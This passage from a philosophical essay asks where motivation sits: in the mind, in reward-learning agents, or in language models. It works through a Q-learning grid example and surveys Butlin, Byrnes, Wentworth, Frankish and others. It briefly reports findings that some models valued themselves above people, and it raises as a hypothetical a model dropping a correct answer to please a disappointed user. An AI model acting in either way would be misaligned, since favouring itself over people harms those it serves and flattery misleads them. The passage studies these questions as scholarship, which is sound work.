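Dennett replied that scientists can usefully ascribe simpler relatives of belief to parts of the brain. But they can also ascribe simpler relatives of desire this way, so whichever side is right, the dispute gives no reason to treat belief and desire differently.

Hunter, in *The Nature of Believing*, reaches a similar view of belief by a different argument. He thinks that believing something is more like being in a place than like having an object inside one's head. When Tamar arrives in London, she doesn't gain a new ability to walk, but she can now walk along Regent Street. When she comes to believe that there is a tube station at Covent Garden, she likewise gains no new ability, but she has a new reason to use the abilities she has. Hunter adds that we can count the books a woman owns, but not her *ownings* of them, and that it is equally odd to ask how many *believings* of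 a single fact she has.

The point about counting doesn't show that belief has no effects, because uncountable conditions can have them. Nobody counts a wall's dampnesses, but damp still rots the plaster. Hunter accepts this, and argues separately that belief has no effects. His account is still a useful reminder that "in the mind" need not mean "inside the head". He thinks that plants have wants but no beliefs. But by a plant's want he means only a lack, so this difference between wanting and belief doesn't place anything that *moves* an animal outside its mind.

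The argument also can't rely on the fact that motivation depends on the body. A driver keeps her car in its lane by watching the road. Her seeing is part of regulating where the car goes, and she couldn't do it without eyes, but it is mental all the same. A defender will answer that seeing is mental because it models the road, whereas motivation only regulates. That answer requires stronger premises than the original ones:

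1. A state is mental only if it is part of modelling.
2. Nothing that is part of regulation is also part of modelling.
3. Motivation is part of regulation.
4. So motivation is not mental.

This version is valid, but the driver's view of the road is a counterexample to its second premise. So is the call of Millikan's hen, which both indicates where the food is and brings the chicks to it. The defender could claim only that *motivation* is never part of modelling, but that is very close to the argument's conclusion, and it is false on every account that treats desires as representations of what is good or what to do. The first premise also has a problem. Unless forming plans counts as modelling, it implies that the nurse's intention to stay until seven is not a mental state, though it is as clear an example of one as her belief that it is now half past six.

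### Whether motivation is one thing

Asking where motivation belongs may also be a mistake if motivation is not a single thing. In *Response to the critiques (and encouragements) on our critique of motivation constructs*, Murayama and Jach (2025) defend their claim that researchers treat motives as black boxes. For example, psychologists often cite a "need for competence" to explain why people explore, practise difficult skills and look for signs that they are doing well. Citing the need may predict what people will do, but it doesn't explain how the need makes them do it.

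Murayama and Jach think that several mental processes produce the behaviour people attribute to a need, and that the "need" is a label for the resulting pattern. For example, a girl might look up why volcanoes erupt and find the answer rewarding. The answer raises two more questions, so she looks those up too. After a year of this, her parents say she has a need to master things, but on Murayama and Jach's view, that need didn't cause her reading.

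Murayama and Jach's original article drew twenty-five commentaries. The title of one calls motivational constructs "real, causally powerful, not psychologically constructed". Another, *Motivational whack-a-mole*, is subtitled "Foundational boxes cannot be unpacked", and a third argues that the study of such processes has always been an integral part of motivation science. Murayama and Jach reply that earlier work of this kind didn't go far enough.

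They are right that naming a need doesn't explain how it works. But finding out what something consists of doesn't show that it has no effects. A traffic jam consists of cars whose drivers keep braking, and it can still make an ambulance late. Some motives may have effects in the same way, and others may be only labels. KD's case suggests there can be a common cause at a lower level, since several changes in his behaviour followed a single drug.

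This does not support the numbered argument, because Murayama and Jach describe the underlying processes as mental. But it makes it unlikely that everything people call motivation belongs in the same category. Their criticism mainly concerns motives for complex behaviour, and they think modelling these on hunger, which has much clearer bodily causes, is misleading.

### Disputes about words and disputes about facts

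The numbered argument succeeds for needs. On most tests they lie outside the mind, because someone can need something without representing it, feeling the need or acting on it. Desires and intentions count as mental on most tests, however much they depend on the body. Urges could be classed either way, and some of the disagreement about them is only about words.

The philosopher David Chalmers has suggested testing whether a dispute is verbal by having the two sides stop using the disputed word and seeing whether they still disagree. If Hunter and a critic stop saying "want", they can agree that the geranium lacks water, needs it to be healthy, and has no thoughts about the matter, which leaves them nothing to argue about. Similarly, two people who stop asking whether thirst is "mental" may agree that it begins with a change in the blood, that it feels unpleasant, that it leads a woman to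 the tap because she believes the tap works, and that she can't reason herself out of it. They differ only over which of these facts should make thirst count as "mental".

Other disagreements would remain even if the wording changed. Nave and Kiefer think a system that isn't alive lacks something, however well it regulates, while a functionalist thinks the right organisation is enough. *Desire homuncularism* connects this disagreement with ethics, since a system that really cares about something plausibly has interests of its own. Even without the word "desire", people would have to decide whether such a system could be harmed.

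Experiments can test how far urges depend on what a person believes. Reuven Dar and colleagues (2010) asked flight attendants who smoked to rate their craving during short and long flights, on which they couldn't smoke. Craving rose as landing approached, and it was stronger at the end of a short flight than after the same number of hours on a long one. Time without nicotine can't by itself explain that difference. The attendants' craving also depended on when they expected to be able to smoke. Even an urge with an obvious chemical basis therefore depended on their model of the world, though it doesn't follow that they could have argued themselves out of it.

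## Where the goal sits in an agent that learns from reward

A smoker's craving is hard to separate from her expectation of when she can next smoke, because nobody can change one in her brain while holding the other constant. In a computer program that learns from reward, prediction and evaluation can be separate pieces of code. A programmer can change or delete either piece, see what the program does, and ask whether that piece is the program's goal.

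### Reward, value and the boundary of the agent

*Reinforcement learning* is the study of how an agent can improve its behaviour by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and acts. The environment responds with a new state and a numerical reward. The best policy is the one that earns the most reward over time.

Many agents also learn a value function, which scores a step by the reward it leads to later. *Model-based* agents learn a world model and use it to choose actions, while *model-free* agents choose actions without one.

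In their standard textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto count everything the agent can't change at will as part of its environment, often including parts of its own body. They also treat reward as coming from the environment. A robot's battery gauge is therefore outside the agent even if it is bolted inside the robot, and so is whatever in a rat's brain makes sugar rewarding. The agent is only the part that learns and chooses. This boundary was never meant to mark where a mind ends, so it doesn't support the idea that motivation lies outside the mind.

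Sutton and Barto also put forward the *reward hypothesis*, that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single number. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, call this one of the dogmas that have shaped the field. One reason to doubt it is that some people seem unwilling to trade their loyalties for any amount of other goods. If rewards simply add up, and a friend's life has any finite value, enough biscuits will outweigh it. But even if the hypothesis is true, a trained agent need not contain anything that stands for reward.

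### A robot and two coins

A robot starts in the bottom left square of a three-by-three grid. It can move up or right, and each run ends after two moves, so it finishes in the top left corner, the centre or the bottom right corner. A gold coin in the top left earns 10 points, a silver coin in the bottom right earns 6, and the centre is empty.

The robot could learn by a method called Q-learning, which Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, uses to explain what is distinctive about learning from reward. For each state s and action a, the robot keeps an estimate, Q(s,a), of how much reward will follow. After each move it calculates an error:

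R + γQ(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)

R is the reward the robot has just received, Q(s′,a′) is its estimate for the best action in the new state, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. The robot then shifts its old estimate part of the way towards the new one. Suppose γ is 0.9, the robot shifts each estimate halfway, and every estimate starts at zero.

The first time the robot goes up twice and gets the gold coin, its estimate for the second move rises from 0 to 5. Its estimate for the first move stays at 0, because the robot had not yet found a reward beyond the next square when it made that move. On the second trip, the estimate for the first move rises to half of 0.9 × 5, or 2.25, and the estimate for the second rises to 7.5. After many trips the two estimates settle at 9 and 10, so the robot rates moving to the square above the start at 9 even though that square gives no reward.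 The estimates for going right twice settle at 5.4 and 6.

Suppose three robots have learned to get the gold coin. The first keeps only a fixed policy, a list of the move to make in each square. The second keeps its estimates and always takes the move with the highest one. The third plans its route afresh on every run, using a world model that predicts where each move leads and which coin is there, and a separate table of what each coin is worth. The programmer then switches off the reward signal and makes some changes.

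| Change after training | Fixed policy | Stored values | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, except that rewards stop | Up, up | Up, up | Up, up |
| The gold coin moves to the centre | Up, up, to an empty corner | Up, up, to an empty corner | To the centre, once its model shows the coin there |
| The gold coin becomes worthless | Up, up | Up, up | Right, right, once its table shows the coin is worth 0 |

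If the programmer switches the reward signal back on, the second robot will learn that the gold coin is worthless, but only after three more trips to it. The first trip cuts its estimate for the second move from 10 to 5 and leaves its estimate for the first move at 9. The next two trips lower the estimate for the first move to 6.75 and then to 4.5. This is below the 5.4 for going right, so the robot turns right on the fourth run. This robot resembles an animal acting out of habit, while the planner is more like a recently trained rat that stops working for a food once it has eaten its fill.

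The planner does better only because it receives updates about where the coin is. Without them, it would also walk to the empty corner. The second robot could reach the coin after it moved if it could see the coin and had trained with it in many places. But it has no separate record of what the coin is worth that someone could change without retraining it.

### Which part is the goal

The reward explains why all three robots go up, but they keep going up without it, so it doesn't direct them on any particular run. It might still be the standard for judging how well they are doing, and a defender of the reward hypothesis could understand it that way.

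The fixed policy directs the first robot, but nothing in it represents a coin. *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* distinguishes a system that *learns*, meaning that its behaviour adapts to its surroundings, from one that *learns about* its surroundings, meaning that it has an internal map that it corrects. The first robot has only learned, because reward shaped its policy but left no representation of reward in it.

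The second robot's stored values look more like wants, since they rank one move above another. But each value mixes how good an outcome is with how far away and how likely it is. The 9 for moving up could mean a coin worth 10 on the next move, or a half chance of a coin worth 20, and the robot doesn't record which. Like the postman's overall reluctance to pass the dog, the value combines in one quantity what a belief and a desire would keep separate. Anyone who says that modelling and motivation must be different states has to explain why this robot works so well with only one kind of number.

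The planner's table is the best candidate for a desire with content. If the programmer swaps the 10 and the 6 in the table, the planner turns right, but its predictions about where each move leads don't change. But the table is a goal only because of how the planner uses it. A planner that looked for the *lowest* total would head for the empty centre using the same table.

The agent's goal also depends on the distinctions its world model draws. If the model recorded only that a square held "a coin", the planner couldn't prefer gold to silver, whatever numbers the programmer wrote in the table. Aronowitz, in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that it is incomplete to identify an agent's values with either the expected value of its actions or the intrinsic reward of outcomes. Some of what it values may show in how it divides up the possibilities. Goals can also shape representations,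 and *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) emphasises that the influence runs in both directions. A robot that only ever needed gold might never learn to tell a silver coin from an empty square. The goal and the world model can therefore be separate in the code while the content of each depends on the other.

### Goals that come from a history of learning

On Butlin's account, all three robots have a goal, because of how they came to behave as they do. He begins with the philosopher Fred Dretske, who held that a system acts when it has learned to respond to one of its internal states, partly because that state correlates with some feature of the environment. For example, a bird that has found red pellets tasty learns to peck when its visual system registers one. The learning requirement excludes thermostats, because their makers built in the connection. Dennett asked why learning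 should matter so much, when evolution or design could set up the same connection. Butlin accepts Dretske's requirement but thinks too many systems meet it.

Butlin's counterexample is AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. In training, AlexNet assigned probabilities to a thousand possible labels for each picture, and an algorithm then used the correct label to adjust it. Eventually a pattern of activity that correlated with pandas made it answer "panda". This is enough for Dretske, but Butlin thinks that AlexNet has only a function, as a heart does. Its answers had no effect on which picture came next, so it couldn't learn to give an answer for the sake of what would follow.

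The robot has learned to move to a square that gives no reward because the move leads to reward later. Butlin proposes that an agent must have learned its behaviour through a process sensitive to *instrumental value*. The process must use information about how the agent's outputs affect its later inputs, and its function must be to increase some kind of feedback over a whole episode.

An agent needn't represent any of this. Using Monte Carlo control, the robot would record the total reward that followed each move over many runs, average these totals, and favour the moves with the highest averages. It would never store which square a move leads to, but the grid's layout would still affect what it learned because the layout determines the totals.

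Like Millikan, Butlin explains biological functions by their history. He models goals on functions because learning, like natural selection, preserves whatever has the right effects. But he assigns functions to parts and goals to whole systems, since it is the whole system that interacts with its environment over an episode. It would follow that the goal belongs to the whole agent, not to its policy, values or table. When the first robot walks to the empty corner, it still has its goal, and it has failed by a standard established in its training.

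Because goals depend on history, two robots that behave identically can differ in whether they are agents. A programmer could record the first robot's moves and train a second robot to reproduce them, as AlexNet learned to reproduce labels. The second robot would make the same move in every square, but Butlin would deny that it was an agent. He also accepts that a person assembled by chance in a swamp would not be an agent. But he thinks a robot that stops learning after its training is still an agent, because the right kind of history still explains what it does.

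The line Butlin draws can seem arbitrary. If every run on the grid ended after one move, the robot would face a bandit problem, in which it only has to find out which option gives the most reward. Butlin says that systems for solving such problems aren't generally agents, because their choices don't change the situation they face next. I find it hard to believe that adding a second move gives a robot its first goal. He could reply that the second move lets the robot exploit something new, its own effects on where it will be. That is a real difference in what the robot can learn. But we can learn more from a robot's history about what its moves are *for* than about what it will do, since the original and its copy would both walk to the empty corner.

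Butlin doesn't claim that having such a goal is the same as having a goal in mind, or that it separates deliberate behaviour from habit. In a later article, *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), he argues that systems that use a model to search ahead can do something we may reasonably call acting for reasons, which would set the planner apart from the other two robots. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) defends the view that model-free agents, like the second robot, can have intent, even though most people associate intent with planning and an understanding of causes. "System 1" is psychologists' name for fast, automatic thinking, so the claim is that intending can be fast and automatic too.

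### A teacher inside the brain

A programmer decides what earns the robot points, but no one does this for an animal. Haas describes this problem, which Juechems and Summerfield call the paradox of reward. The taste of an apple reaches the brain as a sensation, just as the sight of it does, and nothing in the world attaches a score to that taste, so the animal has to produce the score itself.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, has a theory of how it does so. The theory extends the hypothesis about innate circuits from his essay on the Dead Sea salt experiment. An essay in Asterisk explains the theory sympathetically, and its writer had already proposed in 2016 that evolution gave the brain many specific training signals.

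Byrnes divides the brain into a *learning subsystem* and a *steering subsystem*. The learning subsystem includes the cortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum. It starts life knowing almost nothing useful, and learns to model the world, make plans and predict how well they will work. The steering subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. It is mostly innate, has its own simple senses, and produces the signals that train the learning subsystem. Rewards for surviving or having offspring would arrive far too late to teach an animal anything, so evolution supplied more immediate ones for food, warmth, play and company.

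People also care about things evolution couldn't have foreseen. A scientist who makes a mistake in front of a colleague she admires feels ashamed, yet no innate circuit contains the concept of a scientist. To explain this, Byrnes proposes that the learning subsystem contains hundreds or thousands of *Thought Assessors*. Each learns to predict one signal from the steering subsystem, such as the one for crying or for tasting something sweet. Each assessor starts with inputs from many neurons in the learned model and keeps those that improve its predictions. Neurons that represent a colleague's opinion can therefore come to predict shame.

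When someone thinks of going to the gym, the assessors predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. The steering subsystem combines their predictions with what it detects directly, such as pain or hunger, and gives the thought an overall rating, which Byrnes calls its *valence*. If the rating is high, the thought persists and can start to control the person's movements. If it is low, the thought gives way to another, perhaps about going to a café. One assessor guesses the valence, and the steering subsystem can accept or override its guess. In a rat that has only ever found salt disgusting, this assessor might guess that the stick is bad, but the steering subsystem would override that guess if the rat were severely short of salt.

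The evidence for this is suggestive. Fei Chen and colleagues reported in 2023 that the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem contain a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types, as one would expect if most of evolution's detailed instructions were there. But those regions also control sleep, temperature and breathing, which might need many cell types anyway. In young songbirds, some dopamine neurons respond to whether a note was closer to or further from a remembered song, so a reward can depend on something the bird has learned. Fruit flies have about twenty kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of a learning centre. These findings fit the idea of many separate training signals better than that of a single reward, though they don't show that Thought Assessors exist. *Asterisk* itself describes the theory's details as far from validated.

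In Byrnes's theory, the learning and steering subsystems depend on each other. The steering subsystem can respond to a colleague's disapproval only through predictions that the learning subsystem supplies, and its evaluations determine which thoughts the learning subsystem continues to have. The theory therefore doesn't fit a division that someone who accepted the numbered argument might want to make, with the learning subsystem as the mind and the steering subsystem as the organism that does the wanting. Byrnes also rejects the idea that deep desires come from the learning subsystem and primitive urges from the steering subsystem, and he thinks of the two subsystems as connected gears in one machine.

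### Whether a value function is in the mind

Byrnes and John Wentworth, who tried to repair the good regulator theorem, have argued online about where a person's values are. Byrnes places the value function in the striatum, outside the world model, which he places in the cortex. In *My AGI Threat Model*, he describes an artificial agent with the same division. It uses its world model to predict a plan's results and its value function to judge whether they would be desirable.

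The world model may also come to include a representation of the value function, just as it includes one of the person's arm. Most adults have some idea of what they want. But the representation is separate from the value function itself, and Byrnes thinks that simple fish and very young children probably value things without having any representation of their values.

Valuing still depends on modelling, because the value function takes the world model's concepts as its inputs. Byrnes holds that nobody can like or plan for something they have never conceived of, though they might find it rewarding if they came across it. One reader of *My AGI Threat Model* thought deliberation could extend what people can value. For example, someone who has never heard of football but has played another sport can imagine the game and form an opinion of it.

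Wentworth holds that the mind contains only an *estimate* of a value function, not the function itself. He and David Lorell explain what this could mean in *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*. They imagine a television showing a strange object that exists only as computer-generated pictures. Viewers can still recognise it from one moment to the next, discover a scratch on it and be wrong about its shape. It is a thing to the extent that assuming a single object summarises the pictures compactly. They claim that our values are like this object, and that we learn about them through the rewards our brains receive, as viewers learn about the object through the screen.

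A chess rating is a more familiar example. The rating estimates a player's strength from her results, but nobody would find her strength by looking inside her head for a number. The idea of strength is useful because it summarises many results at once. If Ann always beat Ben, Ben always beat Cal and Cal always beat Ann, no set of ratings could summarise that, and there would be no single scale of strength to estimate. Similarly, Wentworth and Lorell accept that a person has no values in their sense if her rewards don't fit any consistent set of values.

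Wentworth and Lorell think a person can be mistaken about what she values. She may think she would pursue power at other people's expense, and then find that the idea makes her squeamish and always would have. Only her beliefs about her values have changed. Having a child, by contrast, can change what she finds rewarding for years, and they would call that a change in her values. They compare a drug rush to a fault in a television, which gives no information about the object on the screen.

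The salt-deprived rats are a difficult case for this distinction. They may have begun to value salt or, as a reader suggested, they may have valued a healthy balance all along. On Wentworth and Lorell's test, the right description is whichever summarises the rewards more compactly. A rat's values therefore depend partly on how much of its life one is trying to summarise, whereas the circuit that made it run to the stick does not.

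Byrnes's main objection is about how values lead to action. He argues that something in the brain must be connected to decisions so directly that "people do whatever scores highly on it" is almost a tautology. If that thing were a variable in the world model labelled as the person's values, Wentworth would have to explain how the label became attached to that variable rather than another. Byrnes's value function doesn't need a label, because its connection to decisions makes it the value function.

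Wentworth tentatively gave up his earlier view that people's estimates of their values directly control each decision. People sometimes do things while knowing that they go against their values, so he concluded that neither the values nor the estimates could directly control each decision. He still suspected that the part of the brain that models values has a lot of innate structure, but he said he didn't yet know the details.

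Part of the remaining disagreement is about words. Byrnes uses "value function" to mean a mechanism that evaluates thoughts, whereas Wentworth uses it to mean what a person's estimates of her values are estimates *of*. They also use "mind" differently. If the mind includes every process that decides which thoughts continue, then it includes Byrnes's value function, even though that function is outside the world model. Wentworth is thinking of what the mind represents. A person's idea of Harry Potter is in her mind, but Harry Potter himself is in neither her mind nor her body. So when Wentworth places values outside the mind, he isn't placing them in the body, and his view doesn't support the numbered argument.

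Byrnes and Wentworth have a similar dispute about desires in the comments on *What Is the Alignment Problem*. One example is a man who stays in bed after his alarm, though he will probably miss his train and have to walk to work in the rain. Byrnes says the man desires to stay in bed but doesn't *value* it, because he likes the pillow but not the thought of himself lying there. Wentworth agrees that this kind of reflection is a large part of what people mean by values, and thinks it is how a brain would detect that some of its rewards were misleading. Byrnes doubts that rewards come marked as reliable or misleading. Some people who take a drug say it has hijacked them and others say they love it, and he thinks the difference is whether they like the idea of themselves pursuing it.

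That last disagreement is substantive. If Wentworth is right, the first group have found out something about their values, much as they might find out that a thermometer was broken. On Byrnes's view, the two groups differ in what they want to be like, and neither has to be mistaken.

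## Whether language models want anything

Among real machines, a language model starts out closest to the forecaster with no wants. Engineers train a network on up to trillions of words of text and code to predict what comes next, and it needs no food, safety or rest to do this. Yet people who use ChatGPT or Claude often say it is trying to help, and programmers give such systems many-step tasks. We have to decide what the system is before asking whether it has a goal.

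### Four things that could have the goal

Suppose a bakery uses an agent built on a language model to keep its website prices in line with a spreadsheet. Every hour the agent compares the two and corrects the website if they differ. This is regulation, and the spreadsheet supplies the set point. At least four things could have the goal of keeping the prices right: the pretrained network, the network after further training, the character it presents, and the whole agent.

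Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe how engineers make the pretrained network. Software splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The network receives a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. An algorithm then adjusts the network's connections to make the token that actually came next more probable. The pretrained network can continue almost any text plausibly but can't reliably follow instructions. Given the baker's request, it might just add a second request from the same baker.

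By Butlin's test, the pretrained network has a function but no goal. Its predictions in training never affected which word came next in the document, so it couldn't learn to make a prediction for the sake of what would follow. The same is true of the image classifier AlexNet, whose outputs never affected which picture it was shown next.

Engineers then train the network further, on example conversations and on replies that people have ranked. Imitating the examples is like learning to copy another robot's moves, which in Butlin's view doesn't create a goal. Reinforcement learning might create one. Each token of a reply becomes part of the input for the next, so a network trained on scores for whole replies can learn to begin in a way that raises the score of the finished reply.

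The third candidate is the character the network writes as, such as a patient assistant or, when asked, a pirate who wants gold. The network can write the pirate without wanting gold itself, as Robert Louis Stevenson could when he wrote *Treasure Island*. The assistant is also a character, but its apparent wants are harder to dismiss because the network plays it so much of the time.

Finally, there is the whole agent, which is the network together with its instructions, tools and any notes it keeps. If the baker gave the agent a different spreadsheet, it would enforce different prices, even though the network's connections hadn't changed. So the agent can have a goal that the network doesn't.

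### A player of one game

Keith Frankish, a philosopher of mind, thinks that chatbots have plenty of beliefs but hardly any desires. In *What are large language models doing?* (2024), he deliberately adopts a theory that is generous to them, Dennett's intentional stance, which sets no requirements for what is inside a system. He assumes that the system is a running copy of the model on a server, though he allows that it might be only the activity in one chat.

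He asked ChatGPT about the novelist Honoré de Balzac. It replied that Balzac had married in Berdychiv, in Ukraine, that he was not in Rome on his wedding day, and that his bride was in Berdychiv too. It also advised that a fan who wanted to see where Balzac had married should go to Berdychiv. Anyone who assumes ChatGPT believes that Balzac married in Berdychiv can roughly predict these replies, whereas nobody could predict them by tracing billions of connections. On Dennett's theory, ChatGPT therefore has that belief and millions of others. It isn't perfectly reliable, and in another trial it put the wedding in Paris.

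Desires are harder to ascribe. Dennett credits a system with the desires it ought to have, given its needs, so a dehydrated animal ought to want water. Frankish finds no need that a chatbot would meet by informing or comforting someone. People want to communicate because they are social animals who survive by cooperating, whereas a chatbot neither maintains itself nor reproduces. The dilemma is that treating a chatbot as a speaker predicts its replies, but there is no basis for ascribing to it the desires that usually lead people to speak.

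His solution relies on a comparison with a chess computer. We can predict the computer's moves by supposing that it wants to play chess, even though it doesn't play for enjoyment or to pass the time. In the same way, Frankish suggests, a chatbot wants to play the *chat game*. The game has one player, who receives text and must produce a response that is cooperative by the standards of human conversation: informative, truthful, relevant and clear. Instructions can change the rules for a session, for example by requiring verse or fiction.

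According to Frankish, a chatbot wants to play this game and to produce the responses the game requires, but it wants nothing else. He concludes that it doesn't advise, warn or apologise, even if its words alarm or comfort somebody. He calls such systems "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", where "conative" means to do with wanting and striving. "Bankrupt" is a slight exaggeration, since he thinks they do want to play the game.

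Frankish also considers whether the chatbot's one desire might be to predict the next word. To predict the Balzac replies from that desire, we would have to credit the chatbot with very detailed beliefs about which words follow which. That would give us little advantage over predicting its behaviour from its design and training.

On Frankish's account, the chess computer wants to play even though it needs nothing, so a chatbot's lack of needs can't be enough to rule out other desires. We can rule them out because we can predict what a chatbot will write without supposing that it has them.

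This reason is less convincing for agents. Frankish grants that if we considered only what people say, we might interpret them as playing the chat game too. We credit people with more desires because their talk is connected with so much else they do. The text the bakery's agent produces is also connected with other behaviour. The agent logs in, changes a price, checks the page, and tries again if the old price is still there. The hypothesis that it wants the prices to match predicts all of this, and the hypothesis that it wants to converse well doesn't.

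If we stretched the rules of the chat game so that correcting a price counted as a good move, the desire to play would explain very little, because the prediction would come entirely from the baker's instruction. It would be like explaining everything a man does by saying that he wants to do whatever he has decided to do.

### Whether a predictor of text can intend anything

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, allow language models even less. They argue that words have meanings only if the speaker has certain intentions, and that language models lack these intentions. For example, "A bat is stuck in the window" could be about an animal or sports equipment. If a woman called Sita says it, her intention determines which she means. She needn't have thought about this intention, which can be implicit in the fact that a thought about the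 animal led her to speak.

They give several reasons to think that nothing in a language model plays this role. The software that splits text into tokens is designed for efficiency, so the tokens often don't correspond to units of meaning. It gives "bat" the same number in both senses. The network then works only with numbers, which could equally stand for parts of a protein. And since the network is always trained to predict tokens, they conclude that if it intends anything, it intends to predict the missing token.

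The point about "bat" is true only of the network's first step. Goldstein and Levinstein explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that a *transformer*, the kind of network behind modern chatbots, starts with one list of numbers for each token and revises the list at every layer using the surrounding tokens. By the later layers, "bat" in a cricket report and "bat" in a guide to caves can have quite different lists. An experimenter could test whether one of these later lists leads the network to write about animals, which is roughly what an implicit intention requires.

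The argument from training has a more general weakness. It infers that a network does nothing but predict tokens from the fact that engineers trained it to predict tokens, which Millière and Buckner call the *redescription fallacy*. The inference ignores later training on other standards and mistakes the score that shaped a system for a full description of what the system does. Natural selection in effect scored the ancestors of deer on how many descendants they left, but a thirsty deer is looking for water, not trying to leave descendants. Whether language models have intentions remains open, since refuting one argument against them doesn't show that they do.

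### Starting from the fact that it answers

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) start from the claim that ChatGPT answers questions, which they think everyone can observe. They are more confident of this than of any philosophical theory about minds. They argue that answering a question goes with understanding it, having beliefs about the answer and wanting to give it, so ChatGPT does all of these. If someone objects that desires require something ChatGPT lacks, Cappelen and Dever often reply that ChatGPT has desires, so if desires do require that thing, ChatGPT must have it.

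Cappelen and Dever also answer objections in more conventional ways. One objection is that a trained network can't have aims of its own. A heart has the aim of pumping blood because of evolution, and an orange juicer has the aim of extracting juice because somebody designed it to. Cappelen and Dever think that training is another source of aims, since it keeps the settings that score well and weakens the ones that score badly. They assume that most of the people who wrote the training text were trying to say what was true, and conclude that a network trained to produce similar text also aims at truth.

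But the training text also includes advertisements, propaganda and novels, and it isn't clear why a network should inherit the aims of honest writers and not those of the other writers. The account is also very broad. It implies that AlexNet has the aim of labelling pandas, because training kept whatever helped it to label pictures correctly. Butlin devised his stricter test to avoid that result.

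Cappelen and Dever argue that people can want things dispassionately, in reply to those who think that desire requires pleasure. In their example, Josh wants to run another 50-kilometre race but takes no pleasure in the thought of having done it. They add that pleasure may matter to desire only because it motivates, and if so, something else could motivate a machine.

They consider three objections to the idea that models have goals whose success or failure matters to them. The first is that nothing changes for a model when it fails, since it feels no distress. They answer that a person's life can have gone less well because her projects fail after her death, although nothing then changes for her. The second is that engineers trained the goals into the model. They answer that children's interests are their own even when their parents instilled them. ChatGPT can also choose a goal, such as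 whether to play on from a chess position to win or to lose. The third is that if models had wellbeing, the interests of billions of copies could outweigh those of people. They answer that a model's wellbeing might be real but never amount to much.

The answer about children is the most convincing. A nurse gets her rota from the matron and still intends to follow it, so a goal can be someone's own even if it came from someone else. The answer about the dead is weaker because the woman cared about her projects while she was alive, and whether a model ever cares about anything is the point in dispute.

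The premise that ChatGPT answers questions is also less secure than it looks. In one sense, a speaking clock answers the question of what time it is, and nobody infers that it wants to. If "answering" includes wanting to give the answer, people can't simply observe that ChatGPT does it. Even if such talk is neither loose nor metaphorical, as Cappelen and Dever argue, a word can apply literally without implying everything that it implies about people.

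They also asked Claude what it wanted besides answering questions. It listed five things, including understanding its users and correcting its own mistakes. The list is weak evidence that Claude wants anything, because a network trained to give helpful and plausible replies would probably produce such a list either way.

### Representing the world without settled goals

Goldstein and Levinstein treat representation and motivation as separate questions. They first ask whether language models represent the world, using five conditions from rival theories. A model's internal states should carry information about the world, help to cause its output, support recognisable reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from a process of selection. They argue that language models meet all five, but leave open whether models' dispositions to act are stable enough for us to credit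 them with beliefs and desires.

The best evidence for such dispositions comes from agents that write software. These agents break a job into parts, write code in several files, run tests and revise the code when a test fails. Many also write a plan and follow it. It is natural to say that such an agent believes the code is broken and wants to fix it.

Goldstein and Levinstein give three reasons for caution. Users set the agents' goals, the agents start each session with no memory of earlier ones, and training has given them a mix of tendencies that may conflict. The nurse's rota is a reply to the first reason. The second shows only that a goal may be short-lived. A man with severe amnesia who is making tea still wants tea, and an agent that saved notes could resume its task in a later session.

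The third reason, instability, is more serious. A small change in the wording of a request can make a model behave quite differently. If the bakery's agent corrected prices when the baker wrote "please keep these in line" but ignored them when she wrote "make sure these match", it would be hard to say that the agent wanted the prices to match. Goldstein and Levinstein regard instability as perhaps the greatest threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires.

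They suggest two replies. The first is that each session creates a separate agent, so Monday's poet and Tuesday's chess player can have different desires without inconsistency. This helps only if behaviour is steady within a session. The second is that a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the variation. But almost any output could count as an attempt to please, just as many different rewards fit the same policy in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof. The hypothesis would be more informative if it made a risky prediction, for example that a model will abandon a correct answer when the user sounds disappointed.

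### Consistent preferences

One way to look for stable goals is to ask a model to choose between many pairs of outcomes. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) report in *Utility Engineering* that preferences independently sampled from current language models were highly coherent, and more so in larger models. They conclude that value systems have emerged in these models in a meaningful sense. They also report cases in which a model valued itself above people, and propose methods for changing what models value.

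Choices are coherent if a single scale of value, called a *utility function*, could account for all of them. Suppose a model chooses a swimming pool over a park, a park over a library, and a library over a swimming pool. These choices go round in a circle, so no scale can fit them. Someone who made the three choices by tossing a coin would produce a circle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns are circular. Over ten separate sets of three outcomes, they would avoid circles only about 6 per cent of the time. A long record without circles is therefore good evidence that the choices aren't random.

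When a language model ranks outcomes coherently, it shows a disposition to state consistent preferences, but this is much weaker evidence that it wants any of those outcomes. A well-read forecaster could consistently rank twenty holidays as a typical tourist would without wanting to go on any of them. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people prefer, and larger models might be more coherent just because they are better at representing a consistent person. Coherent answers therefore don't show that the network represents any outcome as a goal, or that an agent would act to bring one about. A better test would be to give an agent tools and a limited budget, and see whether it spends the budget on the outcomes it ranked highest.

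The strength of a model's preference is also hard to measure. Chatbots usually select each token partly at random, and a setting called the *temperature* controls how random the selection is. The software divides the network's score for each token by the temperature before converting the scores into probabilities. If the only options are "park" and "library", and "park" scores one point more, the model chooses "park" 73 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1, 88 per cent at 0.5 and 62 per cent at 2. The order of preference stays the same, but the apparent strength of the preference depends on a setting that a user can change. Millière and Buckner report that Keeling and Street made a similar objection in 2025 to estimating a model's confidence from repeated trials.

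The wording of the question could matter as well. Millière and Buckner warn that trivial changes to a problem can make a model's performance collapse, which suggests that it sometimes relies on superficial features to succeed. A test of preferences therefore needs to vary how it orders and describes the options. If a model chooses the park only when it is listed first, it has a preference for the first option rather than for parks.

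### Pursuing something past obstacles

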